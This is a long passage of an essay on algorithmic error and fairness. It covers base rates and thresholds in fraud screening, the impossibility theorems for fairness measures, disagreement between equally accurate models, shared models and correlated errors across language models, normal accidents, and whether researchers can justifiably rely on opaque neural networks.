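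The claim that machine learning can only improvise within the limits of its training data goes too far. AlphaGo's 37th move is a counterexample, but AlphaGo could use the rules of Go to determine whether a new move led to a win. A bank that fits a model to its past lending has no such rules. If it always refused a certain kind of business, its records contain no repaid loans to such businesses, and the model will probably keep refusing them. A loan officer follows precedent too, but she may notice that an applicant fits none of the usual cases and ask for advice. The model will flag such an applicant only if somebody has built in a check for unfamiliar cases.

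These writers have different ideas of what an error is. Pasquinelli and Joler compare a model to a lens that distorts society, which assumes that there is something to distort. Ananny declines to say exactly what an algorithmic error is and asks what is at stake in seeing it one way or another. Amoore, in the passage Ananny quotes, treats the aberration as normal operation. For a falsely flagged student, Pasquinelli and Joler offer the most useful starting point, because she can argue that the program misrepresents what she did. Ananny's question is useful later, when the university has to decide what to change.

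### Error in disputes over surveillance

In *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*, Aradau and Blanke doubt that starting with a technology's error rate, as critics often do, still works. They begin in the nineteenth century, when the French police official Alphonse Bertillon identified suspects by measuring their bodies. He allowed each measurement a stated margin of error, and larger errors could discredit the operator or the whole method. His rival Francis Galton argued that body measurements would lead to too many false identifications, and police forces eventually replaced them with fingerprints.

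Aradau and Blanke argue that machine learning has changed disputes over what counts as an error, because developers use errors to improve the model. After critics showed that face recognition did worse on people with darker skin, developers set out to collect large numbers of images of faces in Africa and Asia. The criticism helped improve the product and also gave firms a reason to photograph more people. Police forces, meanwhile, called their use of the technology a trial. The UK's data protection regulator noted that one force had used it more than 50 times without saying what would count as effective or when the trial would end.

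Choosing what to count is part of the dispute. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that police face recognition was wrong nine times out of ten. If cameras scan 50,000 passers-by and raise 100 alerts, of which 90 are false, a campaigner can correctly say that 90 per cent of alerts are wrong, while the police can correctly say that the system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of the people it scanned. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the first figure, while a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged needs the second.

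The civil liberties campaigner Edward Bridges took South Wales Police to court over its use of facial recognition. In 2019 the High Court in Cardiff found the use lawful, partly because an officer checks every match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the part of the ruling that dealt with error and discrimination. It objected that the force had never tried to find out, by itself or through an independent check, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The court did not decide what error rate would be acceptable.

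The appeal shows that arguments about error can still succeed. Aradau and Blanke fear that such criticism will become less and less effective, since developers can always recalibrate a model and promise a better one. But a better model would not have excused the police from checking the one they had. Aradau and Blanke are right that error is a poor main argument for someone who would oppose the technology even if it made no errors. Big Brother Watch demanded a ban because of the error rates, but also held that even accurate face recognition would give the state too much power over citizens. A lower error rate does not answer that second objection.

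Ananny is more hopeful about what can be done with errors. He wants people to turn some of them into public problems, meaning shared conditions that nobody can opt out of and that therefore need collective rules. His own case fits the more pessimistic view, since the university acted on the error rate and left nearly everything else unchanged. Aradau and Blanke follow the historian Matthew Jones, who traces machine learning to an engineering culture that values useful predictions over truth. Campolo objects that some machine learning researchers, such as the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, developed elaborate theories of what an error is.

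### Inevitability as an excuse

Telling the public that errors are unavoidable can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for harm done by computers, including the attitude that all software has bugs. If people regard bugs as inevitable, they stop asking who could have prevented a particular one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

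When a trained network makes a mistake, its maker can say that every statistical method errs and that the affected customer was unlucky. This excuse is harder to make for ordinary software, where someone can point to a faulty line of code. Pasquinelli and Joler think people often quote the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful for a similar purpose, to legitimise the biases of companies and states.

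But the mathematics of error supports only part of the excuse. It gives good reason to expect that a network with too many possible inputs to check will sometimes be wrong. It doesn't establish how often the network will be wrong, who will be affected, or whether anyone should use it. The table separates these questions for the proctoring software.

| Question | In the proctoring case | Who could change the answer |
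|---|---|---|
| Will the software ever be wrong? | Almost certainly | Nobody, as long as it judges webcam pictures from thousands of homes |
| How often? | It depends on the training images, the cameras and the threshold for a flag | The vendor, and the university if it can adjust the threshold |
| Who suffers the mistakes? | Dark-skinned students more than others | The vendor through its data, the university through the conditions of the exam |
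| Should anyone use it? | The university did, and then stopped | The university |

An overall error rate does not answer the third question. Imagine 1,000 students, 200 of them dark-skinned, and two programs that each wrongly flag 20 students. The first wrongly flags 4 of the dark-skinned students and 16 of the other 800, which is 2 per cent of each group. The second wrongly flags 12 of the dark-skinned students and 8 of the others, or 6 per cent and 1 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for both programs.

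If a webcam in a dim room records too little detail of a dark face, no model can recover that detail from the picture, so some of the difference may well be unavoidable too. But people chose to rely on the picture. The university could have lent out lamps and better cameras, or held the exam differently, and the vendor could have reported the difference before it sold the licence.

Inevitable errors can add to a maker's responsibilities. A firm that knows its program will wrongly flag some students has time to arrange an appeals process before the first exam. If it doesn't prepare for these errors, having known about them counts against it, at least morally.

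### Errors that no redescription removes

If people make errors by deciding what to look at, they can sometimes unmake them by looking differently. For example, a student looks at the ceiling while she thinks, and the proctoring software flags her. The flag is correct if it means "this student looked away", but misleading if it means "this student is probably cheating". The makers say that their software only identifies patterns, which favours the first reading and makes any mistake the teacher's for acting on the flag, rather than the program's.

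Other errors remain errors however they are described. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because face recognition software had confused him with a thief. Whether one blames the software, the officers, the history of policing in the city or all three, the match was false, and no one needs a theory of society to see that.

Ananny gives another example, involving a written rule instead of a network. In 2021 British air accident investigators reported that the airline TUI had miscalculated the weight of its flights because its software classed every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child of about 77 pounds, when an adult counted as about 152. The investigators blamed cultural differences in the use of the word. That explanation fits the science-studies view well, since the mistake came from how the arithmetic and the passengers' forms fitted together, and neither was wrong by itself.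 Still, however people understood "Miss", 30 such women on board made the aircraft about a tonne heavier than the crew's figures.

The claim that people make errors is therefore right about blame and repair, but wrong if it means that nothing is false until somebody objects. In Ananny's own case, the task force could argue about where the fault lay because it had first established that the face detector failed more often on dark skin. If the vendor's program had worked equally well on everyone, the discussion of large classes and surveillance might still have been worth having, but the university would not have had the reason it gave for stopping.

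Power affects the facts as well as their interpretation, because someone has to be able to measure the error rate. The proctoring vendor could refuse independent verification, while students usually could not take the exam without the software. In *Oops?*, the introduction to a collection of essays on errors, Ananny and Hudson (2025) ask who has the authority to diagnose a breakdown and whose suffering leads to a repair. They add that some apparent errors may be loopholes. Eugene Jang's essay in the collection describes healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software because it makes them money. A patient who wrongly loses treatment has suffered an error, but for the company the system is working as intended, and if it apologises for a "mistake", the apology hides the fact that it chose to use the software knowing it was faulty.

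## What does unavoidable error mean for the people a model is used on?

An agency that uses a model with a known error rate knows in advance that it will wrong some people, though not which ones. The number depends heavily on the rarity of what the model is used to detect.

Suppose a model screens 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 1 per cent are fraudulent. It correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and 95 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent claimants and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so 84 per cent of the 5,900 people it flags are innocent.

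This happens because honest claimants outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number. The share of cases that have the property being looked for is called the base rate. If the base rate were 20 per cent, the same model would flag 19,000 frauds and 4,000 honest claimants, so only 17 per cent of the people flagged would be honest.

A flagged claimant is 16 per cent likely to have committed fraud, but a caseworker who hears that the model is "95 per cent accurate" may conclude that the likelihood is 95 per cent. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of the claims but would catch no fraud.

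The flags are still useful to an investigator, who will find sixteen times as many frauds among flagged files as among files picked at random. The effect on the 4,950 honest people depends on what happens after a flag. They might only have to spend a few minutes on the phone, or they might have a payment stopped and be unable to pay the rent.

### Choosing the threshold

The agency can flag fewer honest claimants by raising the threshold for a flag. The table shows the effect, assuming that the scores of honest and fraudulent claims follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 95 per cent figures above.

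| Share of honest claimants flagged | Honest people flagged | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 978 | 22 | 91% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 950 | 50 | 84% |
| 1% | 990 | 832 | 168 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 579 | 421 | 15% |

Moving from the 5 per cent row to the 1 per cent row spares 3,960 honest people and lets 118 more frauds through, or about 34 people spared for each extra fraud. The next step down spares only 3.5 people for each extra fraud. The agency can't use the model to decide where to stop, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

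Let q be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the harm of flagging an honest claimant (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of missing a fraud (a false negative). Flagging does less expected harm than not flagging if (1 − q) × C_FP is smaller than q × C_FN, which means that the agency should flag a claim when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for the threshold. An agency that considers a missed fraud ten times as bad as a false flag should flag every claim with a probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which is close to the 1 per cent row of the table. The original threshold, in the 5 per cent row, flags every claim with a probability above 1 per cent, which suits only an agency that considers a missed fraud 99 times as bad as a false flag. Perhaps nobody at the agency holds that view,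 and somebody picked the threshold because 95 per cent on both sides looked balanced.

Estimates of the harms can differ widely. For tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. By the formula, a court that accepts the estimate of 2.6 should treat defendants as high-risk above a probability of 28 per cent, and a court that accepts 15 should do so above 6 per cent. Only the second court would treat a defendant with a 15 per cent risk as high-risk, although both agree on every fact about him.

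Richard Rudner made what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

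Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. A software firm can say the same when it sells the agency a score and lets the agency set the threshold. This division of labour is sensible, but value judgements still enter the score. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that scientists make such judgements much earlier, for instance when pathologists decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumour. Similarly, someone had to decide whether to label a claimant in the training data as a fraud for forgetting to report a week's wages. If the labellers counted doubtful cases as fraud, the model gives higher scores to forgetful people, and the agency can't see this from the scores.

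### Why error cannot be shared out equally on every measure

The agency may at least want to spread its mistakes fairly. Suppose its model finds 80 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else in each of two groups. The base rate is 10 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, the model flags 80 of the 100 true cases and 90 of the 900 others, so 47 per cent of its flags are right. Out of 1,000 people in the second, it flags 160 of the 200 true cases and 80 of the 800 others, so 67 per cent of its flags are right. An official who accepts every flag will be wrong about more than half of the people flagged in the first group and a third of those flagged in the second.

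Suppose the agency improves the model for the first group so that 67 per cent of its flags there are also correct, and it still finds 80 per cent of the true cases. It then wrongly flags only 4.4 per cent of the honest people in that group, compared with 10 per cent in the second. Flags are now equally reliable in both groups, but an honest member of the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

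Chouldechova proves that this conflict is general. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are right, FPR for the share of negative cases that the model flags, and FNR for the share of true cases that it misses. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model flags people in two groups, and true cases are more common in one group than in the other. If the same share of flagged people are true cases in both groups, then the groups must differ in their false positive rate (the share of non-cases who are flagged), their false negative rate (the share of true cases who are missed), or both. The only exceptions are when the model's flags are never wrong or when it finds no true cases.

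Chouldechova's result explains a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the firm behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the scores of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both claims correct. Of these defendants, 51 per cent of the black ones and 39 per cent of the white ones were recorded as reoffending within two years. Given that difference, if the ratings were equally reliable and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

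The base rates are open to dispute because courts know about new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing, and a formula that takes the difference as given can't reveal that.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores without a threshold. It sets three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 are true cases. True cases must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negative cases.

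The reason these conditions conflict fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of true cases and x the average score of negative cases. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

With a base rate of 10 per cent, x must be a ninth of 1 − y, and with a base rate of 20 per cent, it must be a quarter of 1 − y. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The result holds for any method of scoring, including a panel of human judges, so an agency can't avoid it by going back to caseworkers.

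### Replies to the impossibility results

In practice nobody needs exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) finds that if a difference of a few percentage points is acceptable, many models can come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and the reliability of flags, even with moderately different base rates. Bell and colleagues confirm this on five real datasets. Kleinberg and his co-authors had proved that close agreement on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are consistent because Bell and colleagues allow larger gaps.

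The earlier example can show how much a tolerance of five points permits. Suppose the model finds 85 per cent of true cases in the group with a base rate of 10 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In the group with a base rate of 20 per cent, it finds 80 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. Flags are now right 65 per cent of the time in the first group and 67 per cent in the second, and no measure differs by more than five points. But honest people in the second group are still twice as likely to be flagged. A five-point difference is much larger in proportion between 5 and 10 per cent than between 80 and 85, so the people affected have reason to ask who set the tolerance.

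Another way out is to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions based on them, as *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) does. Both can hold, but a flag will still be more reliable in one group than the other, as Chouldechova's formula implies. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) keeps the scores calibrated and equalises one kind of error cost by withholding information about randomly chosen members of the group for which the model does better. That makes the model strictly worse for this group without improving it for the other.

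Philosophers have asked whether all these measures matter, since violating one is no loss if it has nothing to do with fairness. Brian Hedden used an example about coins to defend calibration and reject the other measures. In a version with simple numbers, everyone in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In one room, half the coins have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 10 per cent chance. In the other, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above a half. It uses all the available information and treats the rooms alike, but among the coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second.

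The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. Critics of Hedden, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, grant that not every system needs equal error rates to be fair, but they think some of the most widely used systems may. Their view is worth taking seriously because benefit claimants are not labelled with their true chance of fraud, and a model may err more often in one group because an agency collected worse data about that group.

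Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes nearly the opposite position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that whether a score is equally accurate for two groups bears on what an official should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In her view, an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. In the example with equal error rates, the model makes 90 false positives and 20 false negatives in the first group, and 80 and 40 in the second. The ratios are 4.5 and 2, so by her measure there is reason to suspect unfairness even though the two groups have identical error rates.

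*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) argues that a calibrated score need not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, although defenders of calibration often say it does. The paper traces this weakness to an old puzzle in probability, which arises because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a score of 0.2, and 20 people in each group are true cases. The score is calibrated by sex. But if 5 of the 50 younger women and 15 of the 50 older women are true cases, a younger woman's risk is 20 per cent when she is grouped with all the women and 10 per cent when she is grouped with the younger ones. Calibration by sex gives no reason to prefer the first figure, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group one could define. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) similarly proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair.

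These objections weaken the idea that one number could settle whether the agency is fair to its claimants. The numbers are still useful, because a gap in error rates is often the first sign that a model works badly for somebody, as it was with the proctoring software. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect what the decision-maker wants, such as profit, and proposes instead measuring how automated decisions change people's welfare. For the benefit office, that would mean finding out what happened to the 4,950 honest people after they were flagged.

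### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

All the figures so far are averages over many people, so they don't show whether one claimant would have received the same result if the agency had trained its model on a slightly different sample. A result that changes with the sample is how estimation error affects a single person.

Cooper and colleagues measured how much the predictions for a person change when a model is trained on a different sample. They drew new samples from a training set, each the same size as the original, with replacement, so that each sample left out some people and counted others more than once. They trained a model on every sample and compared the predictions for people in a separate test set. In one demonstration, they used the COMPAS data to train 100 simple statistical models to predict reoffending. All 100 models made the same prediction for one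 defendant, but their predictions for another were evenly split.

The researchers call their measure self-consistency. It is the probability that two models picked at random from the collection agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models answer no and B₁ answer yes,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

This measure of agreement is 1 if all models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 random forests, about half the people in the COMPAS test set had a value below 0.7, which means a vote closer than about 83 to 18. For nearly a quarter, the value was close to 0.5, so any single model's answer was hardly better than a coin toss as a guide to what the method as a whole supports. The models' average error rates did not differ much between black and white defendants, so nobody looking only at those rates would have noticed the disagreement.

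Their remedy is to train many models, take a vote and abstain when the vote is too close. With the minimum self-consistency set at 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. On a dataset of US incomes, the error rate was 17 per cent for single random forests and 8 per cent for the people on whom the vote was clear. It would have been close to 40 per cent for the people on whom the method abstained. But the method would abstain on almost half the defendants in the COMPAS data, and a court would have to decide their cases some other way. A variant in which each voting model is itself based on a vote abstains less often but makes more errors.

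Cooper and his co-authors were surprised to find that most differences in error rates between groups nearly disappeared once they dealt with the disagreement between models. They suspect that many published findings of unfairness on these datasets come from testing only a handful of models. Chouldechova's result still holds, because where base rates differ among the people who get an answer, nearly equal error rates mean that flags are more reliable for one group than for another.

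Most of the models in these experiments were simple ones. Deep networks have an additional source of disagreement in their random starting weights.

The agency could have found out that the claimant's result depended on which sample happened to be drawn, and then declined to act on it. A defender of the agency can fairly argue that she had no right to the particular model that would have cleared her, because if all the models are equally accurate, choosing another would only move the mistakes to other people. But this defends only the choice of model, not the decision to act on her result. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects such cases with the legal idea that officials must not decide arbitrarily.

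### Refused by everyone

One arbitrary refusal may do little harm if the applicant can go elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry about applicants who can't, because every institution uses the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one sound applicant in a thousand gets no loan anywhere. If all three use the same model, one in ten gets no loan, although no lender's error rate has changed. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives a practical reason to expect shared models, since few institutions can afford to build their own.

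Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for one job after another without success. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring software, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about firms sharing a model rests on a mistake about hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will stay jobless whether or not the firms share a model. When firms share a ranking, the candidate who comes second at the first firm comes first at the next, because the top candidate has already been hired. With three candidates and two firms, there are six possible shared rankings, and any given candidate stays jobless in two of them. With separate rankings, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate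 stays jobless in 12, so the chance is a third either way. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared model than in many interacting ones.

Their argument works where the number of places is fixed. It doesn't apply to the borrowers in the example, since a bank can usually lend to everybody above its threshold, or to people who claim benefits, since the state owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies. In such cases a second, independent opinion can increase the number of people who get what they should, though it will also let through more people who should be turned down.

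Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that shared models waste information. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting a common algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each firm on its own. If the algorithm overrates a weak candidate, every firm does too, and no independent judgement corrects the mistake.

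Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them does not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from questions with faulty labels, where two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

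Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank real résumés for imaginary firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably bad enough that any sensible firm would reject them.

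When the researchers gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers, a shared model had advantages. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could pick. People who could send many applications also gained less from doing so. Sending thirty instead of one made them about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

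*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from separate research. Part of the high correlation also comes from how it is measured, because two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question make identical errors without sharing any flaw.

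*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Weak models may partly explain why the vote did worse. Still, a claimant who asks a second chatbot whether the first was right about her case is getting a much less independent opinion than she thinks.

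*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures whether institutions keep failing the same people by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If all three lenders refused 4 per cent of sound applicants, when independent errors would lead to 0.1 per cent, the result would be 40. To calculate this, someone has to collect the refusals from all the lenders, since no single lender has them.

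People who are refused credit also struggle to discover what they have in common. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares modern credit scoring with redlining, the practice by which US lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black. Redlining was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map, and neighbours could fight it together. When a score draws on signals as weak as how well someone keeps their phone charged, applicants are refused individually and have no obvious allies.

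### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts interact in ways that designers and operators can't fully anticipate, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that adding a safety device can make matters worse by creating new interactions.

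A well-documented accident with a driverless taxi allows a partial test. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The car braked, but ran over her and stopped. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car pulled over to get out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged the woman about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

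Much of this fits the theory. Pulling over is a safety measure, but here it caused further harm because it followed a rare event and a wrong classification. The car acted within seconds, before anyone could intervene. But engineers could have foreseen the hazard of a person trapped under a car, and Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after such a collision. The accident therefore looks more like a design fault than something no designer could have prevented, and one accident can't show that such accidents are inevitable. It is better evidence for Perrow's point about coupling, since the same misclassification would have done no further harm if the car had waited for a human decision before moving.

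A benefit office can choose how tightly to couple its system. A false positive can wait a week without doing harm if a flag only sends the file to someone for review, but if the flag stops the payment overnight, the claimant may miss her rent before anyone has looked at the file.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was tightly coupled in this way but not complex. From 2016 the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the average was too high for the benefits received. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even in fortnights without wages. Perrow's theory is of little use here because the failure was easy to foresee. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had received legal advice against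 the scheme before it began.

Robodebt often comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, though it involved no machine learning. The table sorts some of the best-known cases.

| Case | What the system was | Deep network? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A fixed formula that averaged income | No |
| COMPAS, United States | A statistical risk score | No |
| Childcare benefits scandal, Netherlands | A risk score trained on earlier cases, combined with harsh repayment rules | None reported |
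| Welfare fraud score, Rotterdam | Hundreds of small decision trees | No |
| Arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit | Face recognition | Almost certainly, though vendors keep their designs secret |
| Cruise taxi, San Francisco | Networks that recognise objects, combined with programmed responses | In part |

The best-known cases of unfair scoring are thus mostly evidence about scoring in general, not about deep learning. A deep network might have made fewer errors than Rotterdam's decision trees, but because fraud is rare, it would still have flagged many innocent people. Claimants would also have had even less chance of finding out why the city was investigating them.

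## Can research rest on a model that nobody fully understands?

A benefit office uses a model to decide what to do about a claimant, while a researcher uses one to support a finding that other researchers will believe and build on, mostly without repeating the work. When the finding comes from a deep network whose workings nobody can follow, philosophers disagree about what justifies believing it. Some consider only how often the network has been right. Others want a separate check on each finding, a person who can answer for the network, or a clear statement of the assumptions behind its error rate.

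### Believing a reliable process

Computer simulations raised the problem before deep networks did. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend belief in the results of simulations too long for anyone to check step by step. They build on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Goldman gives the example of a good cup of espresso. If it came from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than if it came from an unreliable machine by luck, provided the same machine is still available.

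Durán and Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe the result of a large simulation, even though nobody can survey every step behind it, if evidence from outside the calculation shows that the simulation is reliable. This evidence can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement, though they consider expert judgement weak on its own. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and validation compares the results with measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. For example, one team simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with a model that follows individual people, and again with a model that follows whole populations.

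Goldman does not require the believer to defend the process, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on a test of its reliability to be able to give reasons for thinking that the test is also reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

They expect their account to extend to other uses of computers, but part of the support for it doesn't apply to deep networks. An engineer can verify that the software multiplies the weights correctly, but no equations are stated in advance for the weights to solve. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. The remaining support comes mainly from validation and the track record.

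Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record is not enough to justify relying on a model in research. Networks that do equally well on the test data can behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to contain them all.

He then asks whether scientists could trust a network for the same reasons they trust an instrument. The mercury in a thermometer expands with heat whether or not anyone knows why, and seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes without an adequate theory of optics. A simulation has no such physical process behind its results, but people chose its equations and know when its numerical methods work. A deep network has neither kind of support, because no law of nature ties its output to what it describes and nobody can state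 the principles that its weights implement.

Comparing the network to a human expert does not help either. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because another mathematician could check the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. Duede nevertheless thinks that scientists can be justified in believing a network reliable, and he takes their successes as evidence of this. He concludes that this justification is of a new kind that philosophers have yet to describe. He expects experiments on the networks themselves to supply part of the justification.

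The contrast with telescopes is less sharp than he makes it, because astronomers also had to test their instruments to find out where they failed. But a physical law gives reason to expect an instrument to behave similarly between the tested points. A thermometer that is right at 20 degrees and at 30 will not be wildly wrong at 25, whereas a network can get two nearly identical pictures right and fail on a third that looks the same. A successful test of a network is therefore some evidence that it will work on similar cases, but weaker evidence than a successful test of a thermometer would be.

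### Findings that somebody checks separately

In many projects, researchers don't have to trust the network's output. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity is harmless in the context of discovery and gives two cases.

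Mathematicians who study knots, for example, suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from its algebraic description. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so a connection probably existed. They then checked how strongly the network's loss responded to each measurement and narrowed the search to three. They used these three to form a conjecture, constructed knots that refuted it, and then revised the conjecture and proved it with a proof that others can check without the network.

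The other case is a neural network that forecasts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The researchers scored forecasts by the probability that a randomly chosen place with an aftershock gets a higher value than a randomly chosen place without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, which seismologists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Duede holds that a theory revised in light of this finding needs the usual evidence from geophysics, and that the network provides none.

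A follow-up to the earthquake case supports his insistence on separate evidence. *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) shows that a formula with two fitted numbers can match the score of the network, which had more than 13,000. The network's high score was evidence that the old theory was poor, as the researchers thought, but not that the pattern was too complicated for a simple model. Researchers who treat a network as a source of hints still need to try a simpler model before they interpret those hints.

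### Someone to answer for the result

Much research depends on work that no single researcher could check. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely shared view that this dependence is acceptable only where researchers trust one another. Trust here means more than expecting things to go well, because it can be betrayed. Researchers are betrayed when a colleague invents data, but not when a thermometer breaks. They can therefore trust only someone who is able to answer for what they do.

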